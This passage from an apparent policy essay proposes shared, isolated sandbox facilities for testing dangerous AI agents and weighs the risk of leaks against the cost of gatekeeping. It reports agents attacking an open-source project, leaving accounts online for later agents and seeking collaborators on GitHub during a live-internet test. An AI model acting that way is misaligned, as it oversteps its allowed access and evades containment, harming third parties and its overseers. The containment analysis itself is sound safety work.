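Exploit development is at a higher access level than public tasks because its results can be dangerous even if the agent never escapes. A capture-the-flag solution breaks into a server built for practice, but a new exploit for real software works on real computers. Someone who stole a laptop containing one could do as much harm as an escaped agent.

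The third step should be rare, because a group can often simulate whatever it needs the internet for. In July, AISI's agent attacked an open-source project. In September, AISI reported on simulations of similar attacks and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI learned this without involving a real maintainer.

Starting with limited tests also saves money. France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to identify the decision their results will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile, according to AISI. If an agent can't install a copy of a small model on the next virtual machine, there is little reason to pay for a test of whether it could do so across the internet.

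A group that wants to move up a step should show the host its records from its current step, including the results of an alarm drill and an account of what the alarms missed.

### When one fault reaches every project

The most serious objection to a shared facility is that a single fault could affect everyone in it. A facility for 50 small groups could have the same kind of fault as OpenAI's shared package service or Irregular's open connection.

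Sharing can still be worthwhile if the shared sandbox is less likely to leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups test alone and each has a 5% chance per year of a sandbox leak. On average one group has a leak each year, and the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. If the groups instead share a professionally run sandbox with a 1% chance of a leak per year, the average number of groups affected falls to 0.2 a year, but any leak exposes all 20 at once.

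If 20 simultaneous leaks did only 20 times the damage of one, sharing would be five times safer. They could do far more, because agents that find one another can pool their discoveries, and one response team would have to deal with everything at the same time. Let q be the yearly chance that the shared sandbox leaks, and m the number of times worse each leak is when all of them happen together. Sharing reduces the expected damage only if

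q × m < 5%

With m = 10, the shared sandbox has to leak less than once in 200 years, and the 1% facility in the example would be worse than 20 amateurs. Nobody knows the value of m, so a facility should try to bring it closer to 1 by keeping projects separate.

Under per-project separation, each project gets its own virtual machines, network, passwords and storage, which the host wipes or replaces afterwards. Projects can share staff, advice and master copies of software, but nothing an agent can write to. OpenAI's package service broke this rule. If a facility follows it, a leak in one project stays in that project unless the agent also breaks the barrier between projects.

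That barrier has to be a security barrier. CloudLab isolates experiments from one another to make their performance predictable, but it does not guarantee the privacy of data on its networks. A host could easily mistake this isolation for containment. SPHERE does better in one respect, because it strictly separates the network that controls the testbed from the one that carries experiments.

Even good internal separation can fail once agents are online. During AISI's July test, one agent left accounts online for later agents and posted public offers on GitHub to work with others on the same challenge. A facility should therefore run live-internet tests one at a time and remove anything an agent has posted before starting the next test.

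Projects share the software that separates them, and they also share the staff. A vulnerability in the hypervisor affects every project running on it. For the third step, a facility should therefore use separate physical machines, and a country would be safer with two or three modest facilities than one large one. SPHERE's control software can already manage sites that different teams run with different hardware. Using it this way would divide the staff and machines among sites, but the sites would still share the control software, so at least one should use different software.

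A fault can also stop every group's work. If a shared host had to pause for two months, as AISI did with its riskiest tests, a doctoral student might miss a conference deadline and be tempted to finish the work at home. Separation helps here too, because the host can suspend one project or type of test and let the others continue.

### Gatekeeping, queues and governments

A host decides who gets access, and it may not decide fairly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The risk is clear at NAIRR, whose private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). There is no sign that any of them has blocked a project, but a group whose findings might embarrass a partner would be relying on that partner's generosity.

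Published rules would reduce the problem. The host could refuse a test that it can't contain, but couldn't refuse one because it dislikes the subject. It would have to answer within a fixed time, give reasons and allow an appeal to people outside the facility. It would have no say over what the group publishes, except that it could require a short, fixed delay so that flaws can be repaired. A group that is still refused can run the first-step tests, and many of the second-step tests, without anyone's permission.

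Queues are likely, as they already are for evaluators of closed models. Axios reported in July that these evaluators often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, and that some now get days to study a model instead of weeks. Long waits are especially harmful for open-weight models, because criminals can start using them on the day of release. A facility could keep some hours free for new models and turn away tests that would work just as well on a sealed computer at home. If the third step stays rare, the queue for it should be manageable.

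State control is harder to avoid, since governments pay for most of these resources. The NSF funds SPHERE, NDIF and the NAIRR centre, so one budget decision in Washington could hurt all three. Governments can also be secretive. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August the administration finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but did not release the document or the measures it uses. A facility this secretive would be no use to people who want independent testing. Universities operate SPHERE and NAIRR's new centre, which gives both some distance from the government. Money from foundations or a second country would give them more.

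Groups outside rich countries have fewer places to test dangerous agents safely. NAIRR serves the American research community. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a small group of governments that agrees on how to test AI. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, of which Kenya is the only one in Africa and none are in Latin America. A collective in Lagos or Lima can download the same model as one in London, but local companies may be less able to recover from an accident.

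SPHERE's predecessor shows that this isn't inevitable. Over about 20 years, it served more than 1,000 researchers in 46 countries, and nearly all of them could work remotely. A new facility could reserve places for such groups and charge them less. It would also have to arrange in advance who contacts a victim in the group's own country and in what language.
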